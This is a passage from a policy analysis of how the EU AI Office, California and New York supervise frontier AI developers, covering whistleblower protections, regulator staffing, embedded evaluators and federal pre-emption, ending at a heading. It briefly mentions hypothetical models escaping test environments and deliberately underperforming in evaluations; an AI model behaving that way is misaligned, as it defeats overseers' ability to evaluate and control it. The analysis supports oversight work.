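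The licensed examiners would go furthest towards giving DIGIT the kind of power DFS has over banks. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that experts with the same technical background as a company's researchers could question its claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". Snyder said that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had limited access to information and only a few days to review it. Under the current law, DIGIT could not have demanded more information or time for them.

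Licensing alone would not make the examiners independent, particularly if developers could choose and pay them. DFS has dealt with this problem in banking. PwC had softened a report to regulators about a bank after pressure from the bank's executives. In 2014, DFS barred a consulting arm of PwC from some work for 24 months and obtained $25 million from the firm. DFS could punish PwC because it controlled the firm's access to work at the banks it regulates. A state that licensed AI examiners would have similar power over them, even if it did not license the developers themselves.

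New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026. If the bill does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, the same month DIGIT starts work under the weaker law.

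## Channels for employees to report to regulators

If a developer promises its outside testers two weeks to test a model but gives them three days, the testers, the staff who arranged their access and the managers who moved the launch date know about it. No authority in the three jurisdictions routinely questions these people. An employee who reports the shortened test gives officials a reason to investigate and can tell them which documents to ask for. The employee can also reveal that the company left a damaging message out of its answer to an information request.

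Tips have worked well in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has obtained more than $6.3 billion in penalties through its whistleblower programme since 2010, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the SEC pays for successful tips. The AI Office offers no rewards and SB 53 doesn't provide for any, so AI employees have less to gain from taking the risk of reporting.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

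The AI Office opened an online reporting channel on 24 November 2025, more than eight months before the Commission could fine a model provider. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is open to people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members among them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies and advised the Office on the channel's policies, adds contractors and suppliers in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025).

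People can report possible breaches of the AI Act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone reporting a shortened test therefore doesn't need to work out first which article it might breach.

They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials put questions to an anonymous person, such as how they know that testing lasted three days. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives the deadlines:

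- confirmation of receipt within seven working days
- a decision on whether the AI Office is competent to handle the report within 14 working days
- feedback on what the Office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI called the framework promising but said it could not verify the protections in practice.

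Even a well-run channel cannot guarantee anonymity, because the contents of a report can point to its source. If only five people saw a testing schedule and the Commission asks the company for it, management can narrow the source to those five. Officials could make the source harder to guess by asking for the schedules of every recent test, or by sending the same question to several providers. That would take longer, and the model would stay on the market in the meantime.

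### When the Whistleblower Directive applies

Anonymity can fail, so employees also need protection if their employer identifies them. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *AI Act*, extends the EU's general whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Directive, to reports of breaches of the Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission warned that, until then, employees had no legal protection against retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. Some could already rely on the Directive if the same facts breached another EU law, such as data protection law. AIWI argued that the Directive covered the AI Act from the start because the Act was itself a product safety law.

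The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to ban retaliation against people who report breaches, including dismissal, demotion, bad references and blacklisting across an industry. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds for its actions. People who report directly to an EU body such as the AI Office qualify for protection on the same terms as those who go to a national authority.

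The Directive covers reasonable suspicions and potential breaches, as well as conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. In the sample case, an employee who reasonably believed that three days of testing left a systemic risk unaddressed, contrary to Article 55, would probably qualify even if the Commission later found no breach. It would be sensible for the employee to include that concern in the report, because breaking a promise made under the voluntary Code is not in itself a breach of the Act, and an employee who reported only that "we broke our framework" might seem to fall outside the Directive.

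The Future of Life Institute's guide notes that it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The answer may depend on how courts resolve the dispute over whether the Act applies to unreleased models. An engineer who reported that a model had escaped from a test could be relying on the Commission's broader reading of the Act without knowing it. The Directive helps such an engineer because it requires only that they had reasonable grounds to believe the information fell within its scope.

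National law adds further uncertainty. Each member state implements a directive through its own laws, and an employee who loses a job would sue under those laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission found in 2024 that several states needed to improve their rules on what people can report and how the law protects them.

### Staff employed outside the EU

Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can report through the AI Office's tool from anywhere in the world, but the EU's protection against retaliation does not apply worldwide. AIWI gives the example of an employee in California, who could report to the AI Office but would have no EU remedy if the company fired them for it.

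The Directive has no express rule on staff abroad. The Future of Life Institute reads it as covering people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. That would protect people who work in the EU under a foreign contract or abroad under an EU contract, whatever their citizenship. This interpretation is reasonable. AIWI agrees with it, but that adds little support because AIWI's founder co-wrote the guide. No EU court appears to have tested the interpretation on an AI company.

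This limit matters because several of the largest providers are American, and the people who schedule their safety tests may have no European contract. SB 53 would not protect them for a report to Brussels, since none of the recipients it lists is a foreign authority. AIWI suggests that some US employees could get protection through the SEC if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. They would also have to follow the SEC's procedure, and a shortened safety test might not matter enough to shareholders to qualify.

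The safest course for an employee in California is therefore to report to the state's Attorney General under California law. The employee could also send the same information anonymously to the AI Office, but the Office's confidentiality would be their only protection.

### California's two levels of protection

Under California Legislature's *SB 53*, a "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees can report two things if they have reasonable cause to believe them:

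- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- that the developer has violated SB 53.

The law protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

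All other employees must rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to every industry. It protects employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. It does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights.

SB 53 has made the general whistleblower law more useful, because any employee of a large frontier developer can now report the developer's failure to follow its safety framework as a violation of the law.

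Suppose that three people learn that the sample developer cut its outside testing to three days.

| Person | Reports that the company broke its framework | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the staff | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 |
| Product engineer on the staff | Protected by general labour law | Probably not protected |
| Contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

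Safety evaluators are the easiest case, because measuring whether a model can help make a biological weapon is assessing the risk of a critical safety incident under almost any interpretation.

The product engineer's protection depends on how the company wrote its framework. If the company promised two weeks, the engineer can report a violation. If it wrote only that it "may seek input from outside experts", there may be no violation, and the engineer would be reporting a danger without SB 53's protection. A vague framework therefore leaves more employees unprotected.

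The engineer might argue that they are a covered employee after all. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition could include a large share of a company's staff or only the few people on its safety team who handle catastrophic risks. Security staff have a good argument for the broad reading. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is wider for whistleblowers than for company reports, and the wider version includes theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage. People who guard the weights are responsible for addressing that risk. Until a court settles the question, employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing for certain if they are covered.

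Contractors have the weakest position but may have the best evidence, because developers often use them to attack their models' safeguards and run evaluations. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and the state's general labour law covers only employees. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they were really an employee, but an outside tester hired for three days could not. The EU Directive would cover both, because it includes self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors.

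### Remedies against retaliation

A covered employee who loses a job after making a report can sue. The employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer must then meet a higher standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

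An employee can ask the court for a temporary order before the case is decided, for instance to get their job back. SB 53 requires the judge ruling on the request to consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking a framework. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent, but it requires someone who has just lost their income to be willing to sue a very large company.

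SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously through an internal process. The company must update the person who reported every month and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in the report. Internal reporting could be the quickest way to stop a shortened test, since a director who heard about it before the release could still delay the launch, but a quarterly briefing might come too late.

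The Institute warns that companies may be able to work out who used the process, particularly if they open it only to a small safety team. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying. An employee needs only good faith to report internally, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the process correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

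### Confidentiality agreements

AI companies have good reasons to make staff sign confidentiality agreements, because their training methods and model weights are valuable. But employees may believe, or a company may tell them, that these agreements also forbid reporting to a regulator.

Under the Directive, people who report a breach are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They can disclose trade secrets on the same condition, and no contract can waive their rights. An employee who sent the AI Office the testing schedule would therefore have a strong claim to protection, but one who also sent the model's source code probably would not.

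SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, general labour law prohibits any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents other staff from reporting a violation. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or once a year in writing.

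Neither set of Californian rules explicitly protects an employee who goes to a journalist, even after a regulator has left the employee's report unanswered. The EU Directive protects such an employee in some cases, such as when an authority has not taken appropriate action by its deadline or when the public is in imminent danger. For example, if the AI Office ignored a well-founded report for three months, an employee in the EU could publish the information and keep the Directive's protection.

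California's official channels also guarantee less secrecy than the AI Office's. The Institute points out that the law does not require the Attorney General to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential or to accept anonymous reports. Although the public cannot request covered employees' reports, the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Attorney General must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the required considerations do not include the employee's identity.

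### New York's reliance on general labour law

An early draft of the RAISE Act protected employees who reported serious risks, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final act appears to contain no such provision, and it does not authorize the Attorney General to seek penalties for retaliation.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than SB 53. It covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740*, 2022). It also protects anyone who reasonably believes that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety (Nixon Peabody, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*,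 2021), even if the danger doesn't threaten 50 people.

In New York, the safety evaluator, the product engineer and a self-employed contractor could therefore all report the shortened test, whether or not it broke the framework. It is less clear whether an employee of an outside testing company could, because section 740 concerns the conduct of a person's own employer, and the developer is that company's client.

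Employees who suffer retaliation have two years to sue under New York law and can ask for a jury. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists remedies including front pay (compensation for future lost earnings), a civil penalty of $10,000 and punitive damages. Punitive damages could cost a large company far more than California's fixed penalty.

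New York lacks a reporting channel designed for AI employees. A report to DIGIT should count as a report to a public body, but the RAISE Act does not appear to require the office to acknowledge the report, protect the sender's identity or explain what happened next. DIGIT could probably set up such a channel without new legislation, but it would still have to pass any tip that a developer had broken its framework to the Attorney General.

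### Can an authority judge a technical tip?

An official needs little expertise to assess a tip that a developer shortened a test. It is much harder to assess a claim that a model deliberately underperformed in a test, or that evaluators used prompts too weak to reveal what the model could do. An official who cannot tell a serious flaw from a disagreement between researchers may drop a good report or pursue a bad one.

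The AI Office is better placed than the American authorities to handle employees' reports, because it has specialist safety staff and can ask anonymous whistleblowers follow-up questions. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's Attorney General and OES both need access to specialists and should work closely together. SB 53 makes this harder because companies send their incident reports to OES, but the law doesn't protect covered employees who warn OES of a danger that isn't a legal violation.

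It is also unclear what the Attorney General could do with such a warning. The Institute points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 would protect the safety evaluator for reporting that a model was dangerous despite two full weeks of testing, but the report might not lead to any action. The Attorney General's best option would probably be to sue under the older laws on public nuisance or unfair competition.

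### Figures on use

By early December 2026, the AI Office had apparently not published how many reports it had received, and there was no public count for California either. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports made to national authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but not on reports made directly to the AI Office.

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It does not have to cover reports that other staff make under the general labour law. If the product engineer reported the shortened test and the safety evaluator stayed silent, the statistics might not include the case. Even if the statistics covered every report, a low number could mean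 either that companies were keeping their promises or that employees did not trust the channel.

### What a federal law would add

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to protect people who report AI risks anywhere in the United States. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports about substantial dangers to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. Companies could not use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights. The bill would protect people in California whom SB 53 does not, such as contractors and product engineers. In January 2026, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* described federal proposals as stalled.

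## Staff, budgets and technical expertise

In June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 employees. Just over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, which deals with systemic-risk models. Staff need time to read each Model Report or employee's tip and enough technical knowledge to judge it, so the number of staff affects how much the Office can do with its legal powers.

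### How many people work at the AI Office

The June figures come from Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Agence Europe reported that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

At the end of July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Stan and Virkkunen were probably describing the same unit. A few people may have left between June and July, or only one of the counts may have included support staff. The difference is too small to matter much.

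Not all of the Office's other 100 or so employees supervise companies. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics and innovation as well as for regulation and safety. Lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit can work on cases against model providers, but they also have to handle the rest of the AI Act.

The Office started small and has grown quickly, though more slowly than it planned. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review that the Office had about 85 staff, of whom around 30 worked on the AI Act. By September 2025 it had more than 125 and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Six months after that deadline, Virkkunen reported "more than 140".

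*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission expects about 40 openings for enforcement staff during 2027, according to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applications that closed on 8 September. These are probably the same posts. If so, the new team did not exist when the enforcement powers took effect, and most of it will not start work until 2027. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU budget.

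### Pay, nationality and short contracts

The Office advertised jobs with salaries from $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, and these salaries would be good in most sectors. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and the EU's rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to compete for them.

The Office can hire only EU citizens, which excludes most people who have worked on safety at American and British laboratories. It also faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that even if the Office had the money to hire more people, the pool of European AI talent was "very small". Many European experts move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Hiring takes months, and some candidates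 accept other jobs while they wait.

People hired for the 2027 posts will get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. A fine can come up to ten years after a violation, so a case could outlast the contracts of the people who opened it. Specialists who expect to leave within six years also have a reason to stay on good terms with future employers, which may include the companies they supervise. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the posts but cannot remove that incentive entirely.

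Senior posts were also slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, on 31 July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers began. His work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems suits him to the task. The safety unit still had no head in September 2025.

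The safety unit has hired some good candidates despite low pay. Its early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some people will accept a much smaller salary to work for a regulator with real powers, at least for a few years.

In its call for applications, the Office seeks specialists in the four risks that every signatory's framework must cover: biological and other weapons risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. It also wants operations staff to track each provider's filings and flag "inconsistencies or missed deadlines". These staff could notice, without specialist scientific training, that a Model Report leaves out how long the outside testing lasted.

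### New duties under the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus added to the Office's work in the same summer that the Office's powers over models took effect. The Office now supervises some AI systems, including those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it must check whether chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine and whether companies label deepfakes. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026.

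The original proposal for the Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU, also required the Commission to organise tests of certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. Companies would pay for these tests, and the Commission could delegate them to accredited testing bodies. That would limit the Commission's costs, although officials would still have to manage the process.

*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the European Commission's AI Office wanted 53 more people to handle centralised enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under official guidance. The recruitment call for 2027 offers about 40 posts. Even if the Office fills all of them, some of the new staff will work on chatbots and deepfakes.

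The new duties could also take attention away from models. Only downstream providers have a formal channel for complaints about models, so there are likely to be far more complaints about chatbots. A case about sexual images will also usually be easier to explain to the public than one about a shortened safety test.

### A benchmark from Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that researches and tests advanced AI, had about 250 staff in August 2025, including about 90 in technical roles. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. It can pay more than the civil service normally does and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

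The AI Office looks small beside the British institute, but the two do different work. The institute has no AI law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on studying models, while the AI Office also has to prepare legal cases, answer complaints and write guidance. The AI Office can study the same number of models with fewer researchers only if it relies on other people's tests.

Another benchmark is the Commission's own team for the Digital Services Act, which Virkkunen promised to expand to 200 people by the end of 2025. Voss wanted the AI Office's compliance and safety units to have more than 200 people by the same date. In June 2026, the whole Office still had well under 200.

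### Experts outside the Office

The Commission can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Scientific Panel's 60 members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society. Besides its legal role in issuing alerts, the panel can advise on how to classify and evaluate models. ENISA also supports the Commission department that includes the Office.

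The 60 panel members add less capacity than 60 employees would. They can improve a set of questions in an afternoon, as they probably did for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Office's staff still have to read the answers and follow up.

Outside evaluators can take on longer projects. The Code already requires providers to use them, and the Commission can appoint them for its own evaluations. But Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's staff. The Commission will often want the same specialists that companies hire, and a specialist who has recently worked for a provider may not be independent enough to investigate it.

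The Office is trying to make the quality of these evaluators easier to judge. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators would need to be independent, understand the risk in question and be skilled at testing models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence.

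Scoring evaluators would save officials time, because they could trust highly rated evaluators' results more readily and examine the rest more closely. But the scores would not reflect how long an evaluator had to test a particular model, and even the best testers could miss a weakness in a model's biological-weapons safeguards if the developer gave them only three days.

### Evaluators inside the company

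"Embedded evaluation" might solve that problem. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines it as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An embedded evaluator at the sample developer could talk to the people who scheduled the outside test, and would probably learn that management had cut it from two weeks to three days.

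These evaluators could also examine unreleased models. That would be particularly useful in the EU, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models.

The Office will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027, and most of the practical questions are still open:

- How long should evaluators stay, and can they widen their investigation if they find something unexpected?
- Should they see training data, incident records and the logs of a company's internal use of its models?
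- What may they publish, and on what grounds can the company delay or redact it?
- Should the AI Office or somebody else grade them?

The Office also asks whether embedded evaluators need cooling-off periods and rotation. They probably do, because someone who spends a year working alongside a company's engineers may come to share their view that a short test is a reasonable compromise in a busy month.

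Neither the Act nor the Code explicitly requires a provider to accept embedded evaluators. However, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", and the workshop will cover the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If several leading companies adopted the practice, the Office could ask the others why they had not.

### Pour Demain's estimate of 160 staff

According to Christoph, Pour Demain, one of the non-profits behind the November open letter, found in a report that the Office's projected staff and budget "appear inadequate" and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph doesn't give the calculation behind this figure, so it is hard to tell how much it depends on assumptions about the number of providers or the depth of each check. Pour Demain also campaigns for stronger enforcement, which is a reason to examine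 its figure closely but not to dismiss it.

The figure of 160 is not directly comparable with the 40 people in the safety unit, because lawyers and copyright specialists from elsewhere in the Office also help supervise general-purpose models. If 40 were the right starting point, the Office would have to add about 30 people a year until 2030. It grew by roughly 37 a year across all its units between December 2024 and June 2026, so at that rate it could reach 160 only if most new recruits worked on general-purpose models.

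### A rough estimate of the workload

The simple calculation below gives some idea of what 40 people can do. Its assumptions are illustrative, and the Office may divide its work differently.

1. Each person in the safety unit works 200 days a year, which gives 8,000 working days in total.
2. Half of that time goes on individual providers. The rest goes on guidance, research, management and meetings.
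3. Ten providers have systemic-risk models, the middle of the range that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected.
4. Each provider submits four Model Reports or major updates a year.
5. Officials spend half of their time on providers reading and checking these reports, and the other half on frameworks, incidents, dialogues and information requests.

The unit would then have 4,000 days for ten providers, or the equivalent of two full-time officials working 400 days in total on each provider. It would have 2,000 days for 40 Model Reports, or 50 days each, enough for five people to spend two weeks on every report.

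| Scenario | Staff | Providers | Reports per provider | Days per provider | Days per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 40 | 10 | 4 | 400 | 50 |
| Stan's staffing figure | 36 | 10 | 4 | 360 | 45 |
| More companies and releases | 40 | 15 | 6 | 267 | 22 |
| Pour Demain's target | 160 | 10 | 4 | 1,600 | 200 |

Fifty days is a reasonable amount of time to read a Model Report, question the company and look at some samples from its tests, but it is too short to repeat the tests. If five people spent the Code's suggested 20 business days on each of its four main risks, a full evaluation of one model would take 400 days of staff time, which is all the unit has for a provider in a year. With 160 people, the Office could evaluate one model from every provider each year and still have three-quarters of its time for providers left.

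The number of staff the Office needs depends largely on whether it is supposed to read companies' evidence or produce its own. About 40 people could read the evidence from ten providers, but Pour Demain's figure of 160 makes more sense if the Office is to produce its own.

A large investigation would also leave other providers with less staff time than the average suggests. Suppose the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and each case occupied ten members of the unit for six months. The two cases would take 2,000 days, leaving 250 days instead of 400 for each of the other eight providers. Lawyers from the compliance unit could take on some of the work, but they could not replace the few people who understand how a model escaped from its test environment. Specialists also cannot easily stand in for one another. A unit that is strong in cybersecurity may have only two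 or three people who can judge a biological-weapons test.

### Are the powers only nominal?

Christoph calls the Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and argues that the Omnibus worsens the problem. A stronger version of this argument is that the Commission's powers have little practical effect, because companies know it cannot use them often.

Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that the Office has few companies to watch. The safety unit may have ten providers, while a tax authority deals with millions of taxpayers. The Office also doesn't have to examine every report equally. Under the main estimate, it could spend 150 days thoroughly checking each of eight of the 40 Model Reports and still have 25 days for each of the other 32. If companies couldn't predict which reports the Office would choose, they would have to prepare all of them carefully.

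Whether sampling deters a company depends on the size of the fine as well as the chance of a check. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover whose new model will raise its revenue by 5%, cutting a test short to release the model 11 days early is worth about €30 million. If the chance of a thorough check is one in five, and a check always uncovers the shortened test, the fine would have to exceed €150 million for the expected loss to outweigh that gain. The Commission could impose such a fine, since the maximum is €600 million. But if it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the company would expect to lose only €12 million.

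The Office could check the example commitment without sampling, by asking every provider for the dates on which outside testers had access to each model. If reading and comparing the answers took one day per report, the work would take 40 of the 2,000 days. A staff shortage would therefore be a poor excuse for missing a breach that officials can find by comparing dates.

The claim that the European Commission's powers are nominal is most convincing when it needs to find out whether a model is dangerous. The Commission appears to need an evaluation before it can order stronger safeguards, and evaluations are the most expensive of its powers. Limited resources are therefore a much better excuse for not knowing whether a model is dangerous than for failing to use its other powers.

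More staff would speed up reviews but could not ensure that they finish before a model's release, because a signatory can deliver its Model Report that same day. Even a team of five that started at once would finish its two-week review after the model had reached the public.

### Proposals to check what companies claim

The November open letter asked the EU to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Office would need specialists in chips and data centres to check computing power, and the 2027 call for applications asks for them. They could compare a provider's figure with the number of chips used and the length of the training run.

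The Office could check evaluation results by rerunning a small part of a provider's tests. If a provider reported that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests about biology, the Office could test whether that figure was roughly right by sending the model a few hundred new requests. This would cost far less than a full evaluation, but the Office would need access to the same version of the model.

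Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's parliamentary office, and the independent analyst Maria Koomen have proposed a larger change, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). They want a single Digital Enforcement Agency to enforce the EU's technology laws, a job that, by their count, 315 bodies now share. They would convert an existing EU agency for this purpose during the 2028–2034 budget period and give it power to investigate and audit model providers.

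Pooling staff would help with skills that investigations have in common, such as searching a company's files or defending a decision in court. Investigators experienced in social media cases could quickly move to an AI case. Pooling would help less with testing frontier models, the scarcest skill, because the EU's other technology regulators have little expertise in it. A reorganisation would also come too late for the models now on the market, and could distract the staff responsible for supervising them.

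### The work in California and New York

The American states need fewer model testers than the AI Office, because their laws do not give them access to models or require them to decide whether a framework is adequate. They mostly need people who can read filings and prepare cases.

California gave this work to agencies that already had other jobs, so their size is a poor measure of their capacity to supervise AI. An emergency official may spend one day on an AI incident report and the next month on wildfires. The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) has recruited at least one specialist, a co-author of the Carnegie Endowment's report.

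In New York, DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect. It can charge developers for its costs, so it depends less on general budget funding than the AI Office does.

Reading developers' routine reports would not take many people. If eight large frontier developers each sent DIGIT four summaries of internal risks a year, one analyst working 200 days could spend about six days on each summary, long enough to compare it with the previous one and call the developer about any change.

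A lawsuit takes far more staff and money. A company of OpenAI's size can afford to argue over every subpoena. If it does, the state needs lawyers to take the dispute to a judge, and engineers to tell those lawyers which missing records would matter. A small office might have the money for only one case at a time, so other developers could conclude that they were unlikely to be sued in the meantime.

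## Federal efforts to override or replace state supervision

Congress could end most of California's and New York's supervision of AI developers with a single law. President Trump cannot do that by executive order, but in December 2025 he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and put financial pressure on the states. Several bills in Congress would create a federal supervisor, and some would override the state laws.

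### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before New York's governor signed the first RAISE Act. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a federal law that overrides conflicting state ones. Until Congress passes one, it gives federal agencies several tasks:

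- The Attorney General sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Commerce withholds part of a broadband programme's money from the states on that list, and other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

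The order does not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but one passage could easily apply to them because both laws consist largely of duties to publish and report. That passage requires Commerce's list to include laws that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution, including the First Amendment.

The grant conditions could stop enforcement without a court ruling. An agency could require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. If California signed one, SB 53 would remain law, but the state's Attorney General could not seek a penalty from a developer that broke its framework. A state could avoid this by refusing the grant.

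### Why an order cannot repeal a state law

An act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorised, can override a state law, but an executive order only directs federal agencies. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating a task force does not displace any state law. Developers must obey a state law until the Justice Department sues and a court blocks the law.

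The FCC faces a similar limit. It regulates communications, so a state would probably argue that Congress never gave it power over AI models.

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026 in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its best-known case concerns Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that the executive order singles out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued over the law on 9 April, and the department moved to join the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer said the department's move appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

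The Justice Department argues that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups but exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. A win on that ground would not help much against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't regulate discrimination. By early December 2026, the department had apparently not sued over either law.

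If it did, it would need other arguments. The order suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A free-speech argument is more promising. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. California could answer that the blocked parts required companies to give their views on contested subjects such as hate speech, whereas SB 53 mostly requires facts about their own safety practices.

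### Clauses that recognise federal rules

OES and DIGIT can each recognise federal rules on incident reporting, which developers may then follow instead of the state's. In California, the rules can be in a law, regulation or guidance document, if they are intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to follow them must tell OES.

The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Because New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is normally 15 days, a federal rule with a ten-day deadline might qualify in California but not in New York.

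The federal rules do not have to require developers to report incidents to California, so OES could stop receiving incident reports directly. The clause does not affect the duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

Neither OES nor DIGIT appears to have recognised any federal rules by early December 2026. There were few they could recognise, because Congress had not enacted a general requirement to report incidents involving frontier models.

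### The FRONTIER Act

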